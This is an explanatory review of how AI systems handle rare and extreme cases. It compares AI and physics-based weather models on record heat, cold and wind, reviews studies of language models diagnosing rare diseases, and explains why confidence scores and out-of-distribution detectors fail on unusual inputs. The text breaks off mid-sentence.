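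Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that comparing an average with a single run is unfair because a single run doesn't shrink toward the average. But this can't fully explain their results. On heat records, they found that HRES, a single run, was above the average of ECMWF's set of physics-based runs more than 80% of the time. A run drawn at random from that set would be above the average about half the time. HRES must have had some other advantage, such as better information, a tendency to run hot, or a favourable way of scoring.

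### Which version of the truth?

How the forecasts are scored matters a lot for temperature. Zhang and colleagues followed the standard practice of scoring the AI models against ERA5 and scoring HRES against its own starting analysis, which is ECMWF's estimate of the weather at the moment a forecast begins. The two references often differ on which temperatures are records. When Van Velthoven and colleagues revisited the 2020 forecasts on a coarser grid, they found 7,754 heat records in ERA5, only 2,548 of which were also records in the HRES analysis.

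They then scored all the models against the same reference. These are the root-mean-square errors of two-day forecasts for the records in ERA5:

| | Heat, against ERA5 | Heat, against HRES analysis | Wind, against ERA5 | Wind, against HRES analysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HRES | 2.27 °C | 0.87 °C | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| GraphCast | 1.42 °C | 1.40 °C | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 °C | 1.42 °C | 1.60 m/s | 1.53 m/s |
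| FuXi | 1.42 °C | 1.49 °C | 1.50 m/s | 1.43 m/s |

The standard practice in effect compares an error of 0.87 °C for HRES with errors of 1.42 to 1.48 °C for the AI models. On heat records, the AI models do better when all forecasts are judged against ERA5, but HRES does better when all are judged against the HRES analysis. The same is true of cold records.

Zhang and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They repeated the test with the HRES analysis as the only reference, and again on cases where HRES and GraphCast had both forecast a record, which avoids the dilemma. HRES did better both times, even though this version of GraphCast had trained on the HRES analysis for 2016 to 2021, which includes the test year. This supports their result, but the reference still came from HRES's own system, and Van Velthoven and colleagues found that the ranking for jointly forecast heat records also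 reversed when they used ERA5 as the reference.

The result for wind is more robust. HRES had the smallest errors on observed wind records, regardless of which reference was used to identify the records or to measure the errors. Two days ahead, it correctly forecast 43% of the wind records in ERA5, while the AI models correctly forecast 22–24%. But HRES also raised many more false alarms. About three-quarters of the wind records it forecast did not occur in ERA5, and half did not occur in its own analysis. Some of its advantage therefore comes from forecasting strong winds more often.

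Averaging probably explains part of the AI models' weakness on wind. FuXi forecast 1,096 wind records two days ahead but only 38 ten days ahead, while HRES forecast about 4,500 at both ranges. The outcome is much less certain ten days ahead, and averaging the possible outcomes smooths away the peaks.

### Forecasting a range of outcomes

Newer AI models avoid the averaging by producing an ensemble, a set of perhaps 50 different forecasts for the same day. If 8 of the 50 pass the record, the forecast probability of a record is 16%. The Brier score measures the accuracy of such probabilities. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for a record, 0 otherwise), averaged over all days, so lower is better. If the 16% probability is correct, forecasting it gives an expected score of 0.13, while exaggerating to 50% gives 0.25.

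Wessel and colleagues tested two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on forecasts of heat over land in 2022. For heat records forecast three days ahead, the AI ensembles' Brier scores were 24% and 21% better than the physics-based ensemble's. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. A simple statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's share to 9–16%, but its Brier score was still worse than the AI ensembles'.

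These results used the HRES analysis as the reference, and the AI ensembles' advantage was less consistent when ERA5 was used instead. Wessel and colleagues therefore also checked 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 was still 10% better on records three days ahead and 19% better three and a half days ahead. But about half of the station records were hotter than every forecast in either AI ensemble, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based one. Stations measure a single spot while the models forecast for a whole grid cell, which may account for some of these misses.

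Van Velthoven and colleagues looked further into the tail, with four AI ensembles and a score that also counts how far the weather goes beyond the record:

$$\int_u^\infty \big[F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{x \le z\}\big]^2\,dz.$$

Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability of a value no higher than $z$, $x$ is the actual value, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{x \le z\}$ is 1 if $x$ is at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. Setting $u$ at the old record ignores errors below it, and raising $u$ tests more extreme events. Measured against ERA5 two days ahead, the AI ensembles improved on the physics-based one by these amounts:

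| | $u$ at the old record | $u$ two standard deviations beyond it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heat | 18–34% | 55–62% |
| Cold | 34–41% | 20–42% |

(The standard deviation is that of the hottest or coldest value for the month from year to year.)

The most impressive results are for extreme heat, but they rest on the least evidence. Only 28 observations passed the higher threshold, and the physics-based ensemble had forecast such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. The AI ensembles improved on it mostly by raising fewer false alarms, and three of the four had larger errors than it did on the 28 real cases. The evidence on cold is better, with 203 observations, and all four AI ensembles had smaller errors on them than the physics-based ensemble.

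For wind, three of the AI ensembles were 16–19% better at the old record, while the fourth, a small version of the GenCast model, was 29% worse. Two of the three lost their advantage on the most extreme winds at longer ranges.

The November 2026 review by Messori and colleagues still concludes that physics-based models are better at forecasting record-breaking events. But it left out preprints, and almost all the tests on such events that it covers used single-number forecasts. For heat and cold, the newer ensemble results better show what AI forecasting can now do.

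### Local records and global ones

None of the ensemble studies shows that a model can extrapolate in Sun and colleagues' sense. On 19 July 2022, London broke its temperature record. Every member of the physics-based ensemble predicted too low a temperature 36 and 12 hours ahead, while the AI ensembles gave substantial probability to temperatures near the one that occurred. But the training data covered the whole globe and included many hotter days in other places, so translocation could explain the result. Wessel and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out a limit on extrapolation.

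The experiment with withheld hurricanes is still the best evidence for such a limit, and the forecaster's dilemma doesn't undermine it. Both sets of copies gave single-number forecasts of the same storms, scored against the same reference, so choosing extreme storms would have made both sets of forecasts look too weak. Only the copies trained without major storms failed badly. It is still unknown whether an ensemble model would fail in the same way, and finding out would require retraining one without the strongest events.

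### The right place but the wrong strength

Newer models have improved more at forecasting a tropical cyclone's path than its peak winds. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on storms from 2025. For about 90% of the 41 storms with enough data, FGN gave a higher probability to the storm's actual position than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did. FGN's peak winds were still too weak, while the ensemble's were within 10% of the reference on average. A good track forecast is little evidence that a model can extrapolate, because a storm's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare.

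Messori and colleagues describe the same split in a cold front that crossed the US High Plains in December 2022, when the temperature fell by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, AI models placed the front more accurately than physics-based models, which moved it too slowly, but the AI models smoothed out the sudden drop in temperature. The researchers who studied the event suspect that the AI models had simply learned how fast such fronts usually travel. If so, relying on typical behaviour helped the models place the front but led them to underestimate its severity.

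Forecasters can combine the strengths of AI and physics-based models. For the floods in northern China in July 2023, one team ran a detailed physics-based model of the region but took the weather at its edges from Pangu-Weather, an AI model, instead of a physics-based global model. This extended useful forecasts of where more than 400 mm of rain would fall from 3 days ahead to 8.5.

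## How well does AI diagnose rare diseases?

Doctors have often published descriptions of rare diseases, which gives language models something to learn from. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of 15 studies covering 39,529 cases. On average, the models ranked the correct disease first in 43.3% of cases, a measure known as Recall@1.

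That average combines very different results. On RareBench, a collection of cases from several public sources, Recall@1 was 52.0%. On the Phenopacket Store, which lists the signs and symptoms of published patients in standard terms, it was 21.7%. Ultra-rare diseases, which affect fewer than one person in a million, make up about 53% of the diseases in the Phenopacket Store and 29% of those in RareBench.

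Rarity probably explains only part of the gap. Both Phenopacket Store results came from plain language models, while some RareBench results came from systems that could also look things up. The best plain models scored 20–24% on the Phenopacket Store and 32–46% on RareBench. A third collection, MAC Medline, has almost the same share of ultra-rare diseases as RareBench, but plain models scored only 16–20% on it.

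Nguyen and colleagues rated all 19 results in their analysis as at high risk of bias, 18 of them partly because the test cases might have been in the model's training data. None of the studies tested a system on new patients in a working clinic.

AI can diagnose a rare disease much more accurately if its training included that disease. MINT, a small language model given extra training on rare-disease cases, ranked the correct disease first in 47.6% of cases when that training had included the disease and in 7.0% when it had not. The diseases left out may also have been harder to diagnose, since a system that looked up reference text got only 13.8% of them right, though it still did better on them than MINT.

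### Why a catalogue copes better with rarity

Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, compared seven language models with Exomiser, an older kind of program that compares a patient's features with a curated profile of each disease. They gave each system the signs and symptoms from 5,213 published cases, which covered 378 genetic diseases.

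| | Correct disease ranked first | In the top three | In the top ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exomiser | 35.5% | 46.3% | 58.5% |
| o1-preview, the best language model | 23.6% | 31.2% | 36.8% |
| Meditron3-70B, the best medical model | 19% | 28% | 31% |

Specialists write a profile of each disease in a standard vocabulary called the Human Phenotype Ontology, and Exomiser ranks the diseases by how well their profiles match the patient. A disease with 60 known patients has its own profile, just as one with 60,000 does. Adding a million patients with a common disease would not change the rare disease's profile, whereas when a model is trained by gradient descent, the common cases can outweigh the rare ones.

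A catalogue profile based on three patients may still leave out features that a fourth would show, and a disease that nobody has described has no profile. Matching features also ignores how common each disease is. That is reasonable when doctors already suspect a genetic disease, but in a general clinic it would suggest rare diseases far too often.

The test suited Exomiser. Some of its developers took part in the study, and the cases were already in the format it uses, whereas a doctor's notes would need converting first. Some of the disease profiles may also be based on the same published reports as the test cases. The exact size of the gap is therefore doubtful, but chance can't explain a 12-point difference over 5,213 cases.

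Language models can also consult catalogues of diseases. Nguyen and colleagues report that one such系统, RareSeek, scored 41.4% on the Phenopacket Store when it could use two reference catalogues of rare and genetic diseases. This is higher than Exomiser's score, although the two studies may not have used the same cases.

A simple text search can diagnose rare diseases more accurately than small language models trained on the same cases. In *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) trained small language models on published case reports and tested them on 2,000 others. The best model was right 20% of the time, while a program that found the training case with the most similar wording and copied its diagnosis was right 39% of the time. The model's accuracy was 13% on the diseases with the fewest training cases (typically about 7) and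 30% on those with the most (about 59).

Singh and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary. Reports of the same rare disease share unusual symptoms, gene names and technical terms that hardly appear elsewhere. Some test cases may also have come from the same articles as training cases, which would make the search look better than it is.

### Newer models and added tools

The language models that Reese and colleagues tested are now old. The best of them, o1-preview, dates from September 2024, and most of the results that Nguyen and colleagues combined came from GPT-4 or GPT-4o.

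*Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* tested how well later models recognise rare diseases. Gemini 3 Pro failed in 6.1% of evaluations, DeepSeek R1 in 9.1%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 16.7% and GPT-5.1 in 28.8%. These rates aren't comparable with the earlier Recall@1 figures, because a failure here meant a low score from the evaluators on any of several criteria. The test used only 22 cases, so the ranking of the models could easily change with a different set.

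Giving a language model tools can improve its diagnoses more than replacing the model. DeepRare, described in *Nature* in February 2026, uses a language model to search for evidence and test possible diagnoses in several steps. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it ranked the correct disease first in about 57% of 5,426 cases, compared with 26% for a plain language model. When it also had the patient's genetic data, its score was 69%.

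DeepRare's results still depended heavily on the source of the cases. It scored 73% on RAMEDIS, a set of cases uploaded by scientists and covering 74 diseases, but 29% on a set from a Boston hospital's records covering 355 diseases. Ordinary hospital records contain a lot of irrelevant detail and may lack the clue that would stand out in a published report, so the lower figure is probably a better guide to everyday use.

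### More case reports than patients

A model can nevertheless draw on cases of more rare diseases than any doctor will see. A doctor who sees 20,000 patients in a career has about a 2% chance of meeting anyone with a disease that affects one person in a million. Alan Beggs, who directs a centre for rare-disease research at Boston Children's Hospital, said that he and a colleague "can't possibly keep 8,000 different diseases" in their heads. A language model can process all 69,146 patient histories in ZebraMap, the collection that Singh and colleagues used. They cover 1,727 rare diseases, with an average of 40 histories for each.

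Medical journals overrepresent rare diseases because they publish case reports more often about unusual patients than about common illnesses such as colds. A disease can therefore be extremely rare in the clinic and still appear dozens of times in the training data of a model that learns from these journals.

Tests that use published cases are harder to trust because a model may have seen those cases in training. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided most of this problem in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* by using 158 unpublished hospital admission records covering nine rare blood diseases. The best model, o1-preview, included the correct disease among its ten suggestions in 70.3% of cases, so its ability doesn't depend only on having seen the test cases.

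The models did worst on four of the nine diseases, and most of the easier ones had many more publications. The exception was acquired haemophilia, which had few publications but was especially easy for the models. The hospital records for the four hard diseases also contained fewer words that pointed to the diagnosis. Performance therefore seems to depend on both how much text about a disease the model was trained on and how distinctive the disease's records are.

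Training a model mostly on text about unusual patients could also lead it to suggest rare diseases too often. Most of these tests can't detect that problem, because every patient in them has a rare disease. In ordinary use, if a disease affects 1 person in 100,000, a model that wrongly named it for 0.1% of people without it would raise about 100 false alarms for each person who has it.

ThinkRare deals with this earlier stage, when nobody yet suspects a rare disease. The program scans children's records at a hospital in Ontario, using criteria chosen by experts, and flags a few children for specialist assessment. *How AI Is Speeding Up the Diagnostic Odyssey for Rare Diseases* (Spichak, 2026) reports that it has led to 21 new diagnoses, with a success rate of 70%. These figures imply that only about 30 children have completed the process, and they don't show how many children with rare diseases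 ThinkRare missed.

### Reopening unsolved cases

Cases that specialists have failed to solve are a useful test because a model can't have memorised the answers. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes a study with Boston Children's Hospital of 376 such cases. For each case, the researchers gave the reasoning model o3 Deep Research a list of the patient's symptoms and a table of unusual genetic variants, which in most cases included data from both parents. The model had to propose a genetic cause and explain the evidence for it.

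At least two researchers reviewed each suggestion, and a certified laboratory had to confirm a finding before it counted as a diagnosis. The process led to 18 diagnoses, or 4.8% of the cases. It produced a diagnosis for 10 out of 100 children with neurodevelopmental conditions but only 2 out of 200 children who had died suddenly, probably because fewer of those deaths had a single genetic cause.

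One of the 18 was Kyra, whose muscles began to weaken when she was nine. Just before her 28th birthday, she learned that she had a form of myofibrillar myopathy. ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026) cites a charity's figure of only 60 published cases of the condition.

In another case, the model suggested that a piece of chromosome 22 was missing, a cause that wasn't listed in its data. It based this on a run of poor-quality readings on that chromosome and the child's heart, immune and psychiatric problems. Further sequencing confirmed the deletion.

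Seven of the 18 diagnoses had already been made elsewhere but were missing from the records the team reviewed. The other 11, or 2.9% of the cases, were new. In several cases, public databases already listed the variant as harmful, so the difficulty was in bringing the information together. The model would still help a hospital with a backlog of old cases, because a specialist may not have time to recheck each one. According to ABC News, the model took six to ten minutes per case.

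The study doesn't show that the model solves these cases better than other methods do. No specialists re-examined the same cases without it, and OpenAI notes that similar reviews of old cases also tend to solve a single-digit percentage. The researchers didn't measure how much time they spent on wrong suggestions. If the model proposed one cause for every case, they would have rejected about 20 suggestions for each diagnosis. They also couldn't calculate an accuracy rate, because the correct answers to the other 358 cases are still unknown.

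### Do models settle on an answer too early?

When a model misses a rare disease, it may have lacked the knowledge or failed to use it. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* analysed 928 wrong answers about patients with digestive symptoms. Missing knowledge explained 32% of the errors by Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early model, compared with 4% of GPT-4o's and none of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The stronger models' errors mostly came from ignoring or misreading important clues. This fits the finding by Calderon and colleagues that large models store many facts they fail to recall.

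Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning*, looked for differences between errors on common and rare diseases. They had built Deep-DxSearch, a system that searches medical literature and past patients' records before giving a diagnosis. Three outside doctors examined 216 cases in which the correct disease was missing from its top five. These are some of the causes they identified, averaged across the three doctors:

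| Cause of failure | Common diseases (108 cases) | Rare diseases (108 cases) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Settled on a diagnosis without enough evidence | 24 | 31 |
| Failed to tell competing diagnoses apart | 12 | 18.7 |
| Missed important features | 20 | 15 |
| The recorded "correct" diagnosis was debatable | 40 | 15.3 |

Doctors call the first of these premature closure. Zheng and colleagues present it as characteristic of rare diseases, but the difference between 31 and 24 could easily be chance. The common cases also included many failures that may not have been the system's fault. Excluding such failures, premature closure would account for about 35% of the failures on common diseases and 33% of those on rare ones, assuming each failure had a single cause. Premature closure is a weakness of the system, but these numbers don't show that it is worse for rare diseases.

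Deep-DxSearch was more accurate on rare diseases than on common ones, ranking the correct diagnosis first in 52.5% of rare cases and 42.2% of common ones. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 also did better on rare diseases. This may be partly because some labels were debatable, so a sensible answer to a common case would sometimes have counted as wrong.

In *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, Wang, Yang and Guo (2026) tested four models from around early 2025 on 28 patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a common lung disease, and 28 with relapsing polychondritis, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks cartilage. Given only the medical history, the models ranked the correct disease first in 82–89% of the common cases and 7–36% of the rare ones.

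Ranking a common disease first at that stage may be reasonable, because the history may fit it just as well. But after the models received the examination and test results, two of them still diagnosed only 25% and 29% of the rare cases correctly, while the other two diagnosed 71% and 79%. The most frequent error was ignoring negative findings, such as a test that ruled out the model's leading diagnosis. In nine of the 61 errors on the rare disease, the model chose a common disease even though it had recognised signs of the rare one.

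The study included only one disease of each kind, so it can't separate the effect of rarity from that of other differences. The lung disease affects mainly one organ and has clear diagnostic criteria, while relapsing polychondritis affects several organs and would be harder to diagnose even if it were common.

### What doctors do with a model's suggestions

A model may be useful to a doctor even if its first answer is often wrong. Yu and colleagues asked 28 doctors to each diagnose five patients with rare blood diseases. The doctors answered first from the hospital record alone, then after seeing ten suggestions from OpenAI's o1, and finally after reading its reasoning.

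Doctors who had recently finished their training and senior doctors from other specialties improved significantly after seeing the model's suggestions, and their scores no longer differed significantly from those of the blood specialists. The specialists started with higher scores and did not improve significantly. No doctors reviewed the cases a second time without the suggestions, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about them again.

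Zheng and colleagues found a larger improvement with three doctors and 150 cases, both common and rare. The doctors' average accuracy was 45.6% unaided, 60.9% with DeepSeek-R1 and 69.1% with Deep-DxSearch. The doctors rated Deep-DxSearch lower for speed because checking the evidence it had found took time.

In the blood disease study, when the model's list omitted the correct disease, the odds that a doctor's answer would fail to improve were about 46 times as high as when the list included it. This estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 6 to 5,868). It also combines answers that got worse with answers that stayed the same, and a list without the correct disease was unlikely to improve an answer anyway. The figure therefore doesn't show how often doctors abandoned a correct diagnosis because of the model's suggestions, though Yu and colleagues do report that some doctors' performance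 declined.

Showing the doctors the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect of a wrong list. Aranzazu Viñas, a researcher at the University of the Basque Country, told Spichak that AI errors may be especially hard to detect in rare diseases, because people learn less easily from poor and uncertain evidence.

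## Can a model tell that a case is unusual?

A missed rare disease does less harm if the program warns that its answer may be wrong. Most classifiers already output a confidence score, which looks like such a warning, so the obvious plan is to send every low-confidence case to a person.

This often fails because confidence only compares the answers on the model's list. A classifier computes a score $f_k$ for each class $k$ and converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%:

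$$\text{share}_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_r e^{f_r}}.$$

The model's confidence is the largest share, which can be high even when the right answer isn't on the list.

### Why confidence rises far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that moving an input far enough from the training data usually pushes a network's confidence toward 100%. The proof covers networks built from ReLU units. These units are very common, and they output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

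Each unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the network computes a linear formula, $f_k(x) = v_k \cdot x + a_k$. The on–off patterns therefore divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, each with its own formula.

Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$, which moves it outward in a straight line. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never re-enter it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one forever. From then on, the score for class $k$ is

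$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k,$$

and the leading class pulls away from every other class in proportion to $\alpha$. The shares depend exponentially on these differences, so the largest share tends to 100%. For a model with two classes whose scores move apart by 0.5 per unit of distance, the confidence would be:

| Distance | Difference between the scores | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
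| 1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 4 | 2 | 88% |
| 10 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 20 | 10 | 99.995% |

The proof fails only if two classes have identical $v_k$ in the final region, which would be unlikely in a trained network. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, delays the rise in confidence but doesn't prevent it.

Hein and colleagues tested this by multiplying the pixel values in images of random noise until a network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Real pixels have a maximum brightness, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to images. But when the researchers clipped the scaled noise to the valid range, both networks were still over 95% confident on more than 98% of the images.

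The CIFAR-10 network also gave high confidence scores to ordinary photographs of things outside its classes. Its confidence averaged 80% on photographs of house numbers, compared with 95% on new photographs of the animals and vehicles it was trained to recognize. A confidence threshold low enough to accept 95% of the animals and vehicles would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers.

The researchers then trained the network to divide its confidence equally among the classes when shown noise images, including noise altered to provoke high confidence. Its average confidence on house numbers fell to 26%, with no loss of accuracy on the usual test. On CIFAR-100, a collection similar to the training photographs but with different classes, average confidence stayed at 76%. The method worked for images that looked very different from the training photographs but not for similar ones.

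### Why a probable image can still be unusual

Another approach is to ignore the labels, model how probable each image is, and flag the improbable ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) that this can fail badly. They trained such a model on CIFAR-10 photographs and measured probability in bits per pixel value, where fewer bits mean a more probable image. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits, while images of house numbers averaged 2.39. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the model assigned a typical house-number image about $2^{3300}$ times the probability of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. Two other types of model also assigned higher probabilities to the house numbers.

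A model can assign higher probability density to unfamiliar data than to data like its training data, even if it has learned the training distribution correctly. Suppose that distribution is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model's log probability density at $x$ is then $-x^2/2$ plus a constant. For data like the training data, $x^2$ averages 1, so the first term averages −0.5. For unfamiliar data with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, $x^2$ averages 0.25, so the term averages −0.125. The unfamiliar data have a higher average because they cluster more tightly around the same mean.

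Images of house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs, but their pixel values vary less. Nalisnick and colleagues confirmed this explanation by making photographs greyer, which raised the probability the model assigned to them. Images of a single colour received the highest probability.

The most probable point may never occur. If an image consisted of 3,072 independent numbers from a standard normal distribution, the most probable image would be all zeros, but practically every sample would lie about 55 units away from it. Some newer detectors therefore flag images whose probability is either unusually high or unusually low.

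### How detectors work

Out-of-distribution detectors usually give each case a number and flag the case if the number crosses a threshold. The simplest detectors use the highest probability the model assigns to any category, or the raw score behind that probability, and flag the case if the number is low.

Distance methods use the network's features, the list of numbers that it computes from an input before it scores the classes. They flag a case whose features are far from those of the training cases. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

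$$(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu),$$

where $z$ is the case's features, $\mu$ their average in training and $\Sigma$ a table of how they vary together. If the features vary independently, this divides each deviation by that feature's standard deviation, squares it and adds up the results. A deviation of 5 then counts as 25 on a feature with a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.25 on one with a standard deviation of 10.

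A developer can also train the model on outliers, examples that belong to none of the classes. The model learns either to give every class the same probability for these examples, as Hein and colleagues trained theirs to do with noise, or to put them in an extra "none of these" class.

Researchers often report a detector's false acceptance rate, the share of unusual cases that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of ordinary cases pass. They also use AUC, which here is the chance that a random unusual case gets a higher unusualness score than a random ordinary one.

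### A proof that no detector works everywhere

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved that detection cannot be learned in full generality. This is because a detector trains only on ordinary cases, which contain no information about how common the unusual ones will be.

Suppose, at the extreme, that ordinary and unusual cases look exactly alike, and a share $\alpha$ of future cases is unusual. Accepting every case as ordinary gives an error rate of $\alpha$ and rejecting every case gives $1-\alpha$, so the best possible error rate is the smaller of the two. If $\alpha$ is 90%, a detector that accepts everything is wrong 90% of the time, when 10% was possible. A detector that rejects everything does just as badly when $\alpha$ is 10%. Having more ordinary examples doesn't help in choosing between the two detectors.

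Partial overlap causes the same difficulty, so no method can approach the best possible error for every mix of ordinary and unusual cases. Fang and colleagues also proved a version of this result without any overlap, which applies when the detector's possible rules have limited flexibility but can accept an unlimited number of different inputs. Their later paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), found similar limits for AUC, which doesn't depend on $\alpha$, so the unknown share of unusual cases is not the only obstacle.

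Fang and colleagues themselves argue that practical problems often don't meet the conditions of these theorems. For instance, detection is learnable when unusual images clearly differ from ordinary ones in both content and style. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) uses a weaker definition of learning, under which several of the negative results become positive, though some problems remain unlearnable even without overlap.

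The proofs are a good reason to doubt any claim of a universal detector, but they are little help in predicting whether a particular detector will work on a particular camera. The positive results are also weaker than they sound. For one standard type of network, detection without overlap is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but a small colour photograph has about $10^{7398}$ possible versions, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a training set of realistic size will be enough.

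### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that these methods don't measure whether a case comes from a different distribution. A low top score means the model is uncertain which label applies, and a large distance means the case's features are atypical.

A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was then shown dogs. The distance method had an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs, so it gave dogs much the same features as cats. Top-score methods can make the opposite error and mistake ordinary photographs for unfamiliar ones. When a photograph contains several objects, confidence is low because more than one label is right. These methods could hardly tell such photographs from unfamiliar images (AUC about 0.6).

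Training with outliers helped only when they resembled the outliers that came later. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a "none of these" class. The network put bottles and cans in that class but often failed to put hamsters and mice there. In another test, training with outliers lowered accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%.

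Another way to detect unusual cases is to compare several models' predictions and flag the cases where they differ. This becomes less reliable as the models are trained on more ordinary data, because their predictions become more similar, even for unusual cases.

The example with dogs depends on very narrow training. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, instead used DINOv3, a family of networks pretrained on a huge and varied set of images. They left the networks unchanged and measured Mahalanobis distance without using any class labels. The AUC rose steadily with the size of the network:

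| Ordinary images | Unusual images | Small network | Medium | Large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.864 | 0.923 | 0.970 |
| 200 ImageNet classes | SSB-hard | 0.714 | 0.795 | 0.865 |
| 200 ImageNet classes | NINCO | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.908 |

(SSB-hard and NINCO are collections of images that resemble ImageNet classes without belonging to them.)

This answers part of the objection, since a broadly trained network has features that separate dogs from cats even if the current task doesn't need them. Li and colleagues anticipated this reply and trained a simple classifier on features from an earlier large network, DINOv2, using labelled examples of both ordinary and unusual images. Its AUC was still more than 5 points below perfect on a hard test, and detectors without those labelled examples did worse. Their argument is therefore strong for narrow classifiers, but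 the gap is shrinking for broad ones.

Some measured failures come from mistakes in the tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark that counted one of the model's own training classes as unusual. Correcting this raised the AUC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper presents its finding as complementary to Li and colleagues' argument.

### How well detectors work now

The hardest recent test comes from labelling mistakes. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, searched the standard ImageNet test photographs for ones that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. They found 655, including a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, with the label "electric ray". They then ran 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a strong image classifier, and reported the best result for each test:

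| Unusual images | Share wrongly accepted |
| --- | --- |
| Plants | 1.2% |
| NINCO | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

Even these figures overstate how well the detectors would do in practice, because no one can pick the best detector in advance without knowing what the unusual images will look like. But the last test is exceptionally hard. The people who checked ImageNet had already misjudged its images, and more than half show a close relative of the class on the label.

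Models that match images with text were better at detecting unusual objects when they had a list of other things the image might show. The detector compares the image with the names of the known classes and the names on the list, then flags the image if too little of the total similarity falls on the known classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues asked a GPT model for 20 close relatives of each known class. With that list, the best model wrongly accepted 51.3% of the images of unusual objects. It accepted only 6.0% when the list included the correct names of those objects.

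The model's features therefore contain nearly all the information needed to detect unusual cases, and the main difficulty is determining what to look for in them. This supports Li and colleagues' view that a detector needs some information about the unusual cases.

Detection is harder in use because unusual cases are rare. Suppose 1 image in 1,000 is unusual and a detector performs as well as the best one did on NINCO. Out of a million images, it would flag 831 of the 1,000 unusual ones and 49,950 ordinary ones, so fewer than 2% of the images it flagged would be unusual.

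### A ceiling on selective accuracy

For many purposes, whether the answer is right matters more than whether the case is unusual. A model that correctly identifies a raccoon photographed in daylight doesn't need to flag the photograph as unusual. In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence is high enough and passes the other cases to someone else.

In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied this for rare diseases. They gave each system the signs and symptoms of patients from the Phenopacket Store and compared results for more and less common diseases. "Ultra-rare" here means that a disease affects fewer than 1 person in 100,000, a looser definition than the one-in-a-million used earlier. The table gives the systems' Recall@1.

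| | Less-rare diseases | Ultra-rare diseases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight small open models | 7.2–40.6% | 0.7–4.6% |
| Five medical models | 35.6–46.9% | 3.6–7.6% |
| DeepSeek V4, three versions | 40.5–49.5% | 15.8–22.4% |
| Exomiser, without genetic data | 21.2% | 13.3% |
| The researchers' own profile matcher | 31.4% | 25.6% |

The better small models fell from about 40% to less than 5%. Part of this drop comes from a few diseases with many patients each. Accuracy falls by a factor of about 9 to 25 when every patient counts equally, but by a factor of 2 to 6 when every disease does. The profile matcher's lead is also uncertain, because some of its disease profiles may draw on the same publications as the test cases. Under a stricter check for this overlap, its score fell from 25.6% to 5.2%.

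A simple count shows how much a good confidence measure could help. Suppose a model is right on a share $p$ of $N$ cases and answers a share $c$ of them. It has only $pN$ correct answers in total and gives $cN$ answers, so even if it managed to include every correct one,

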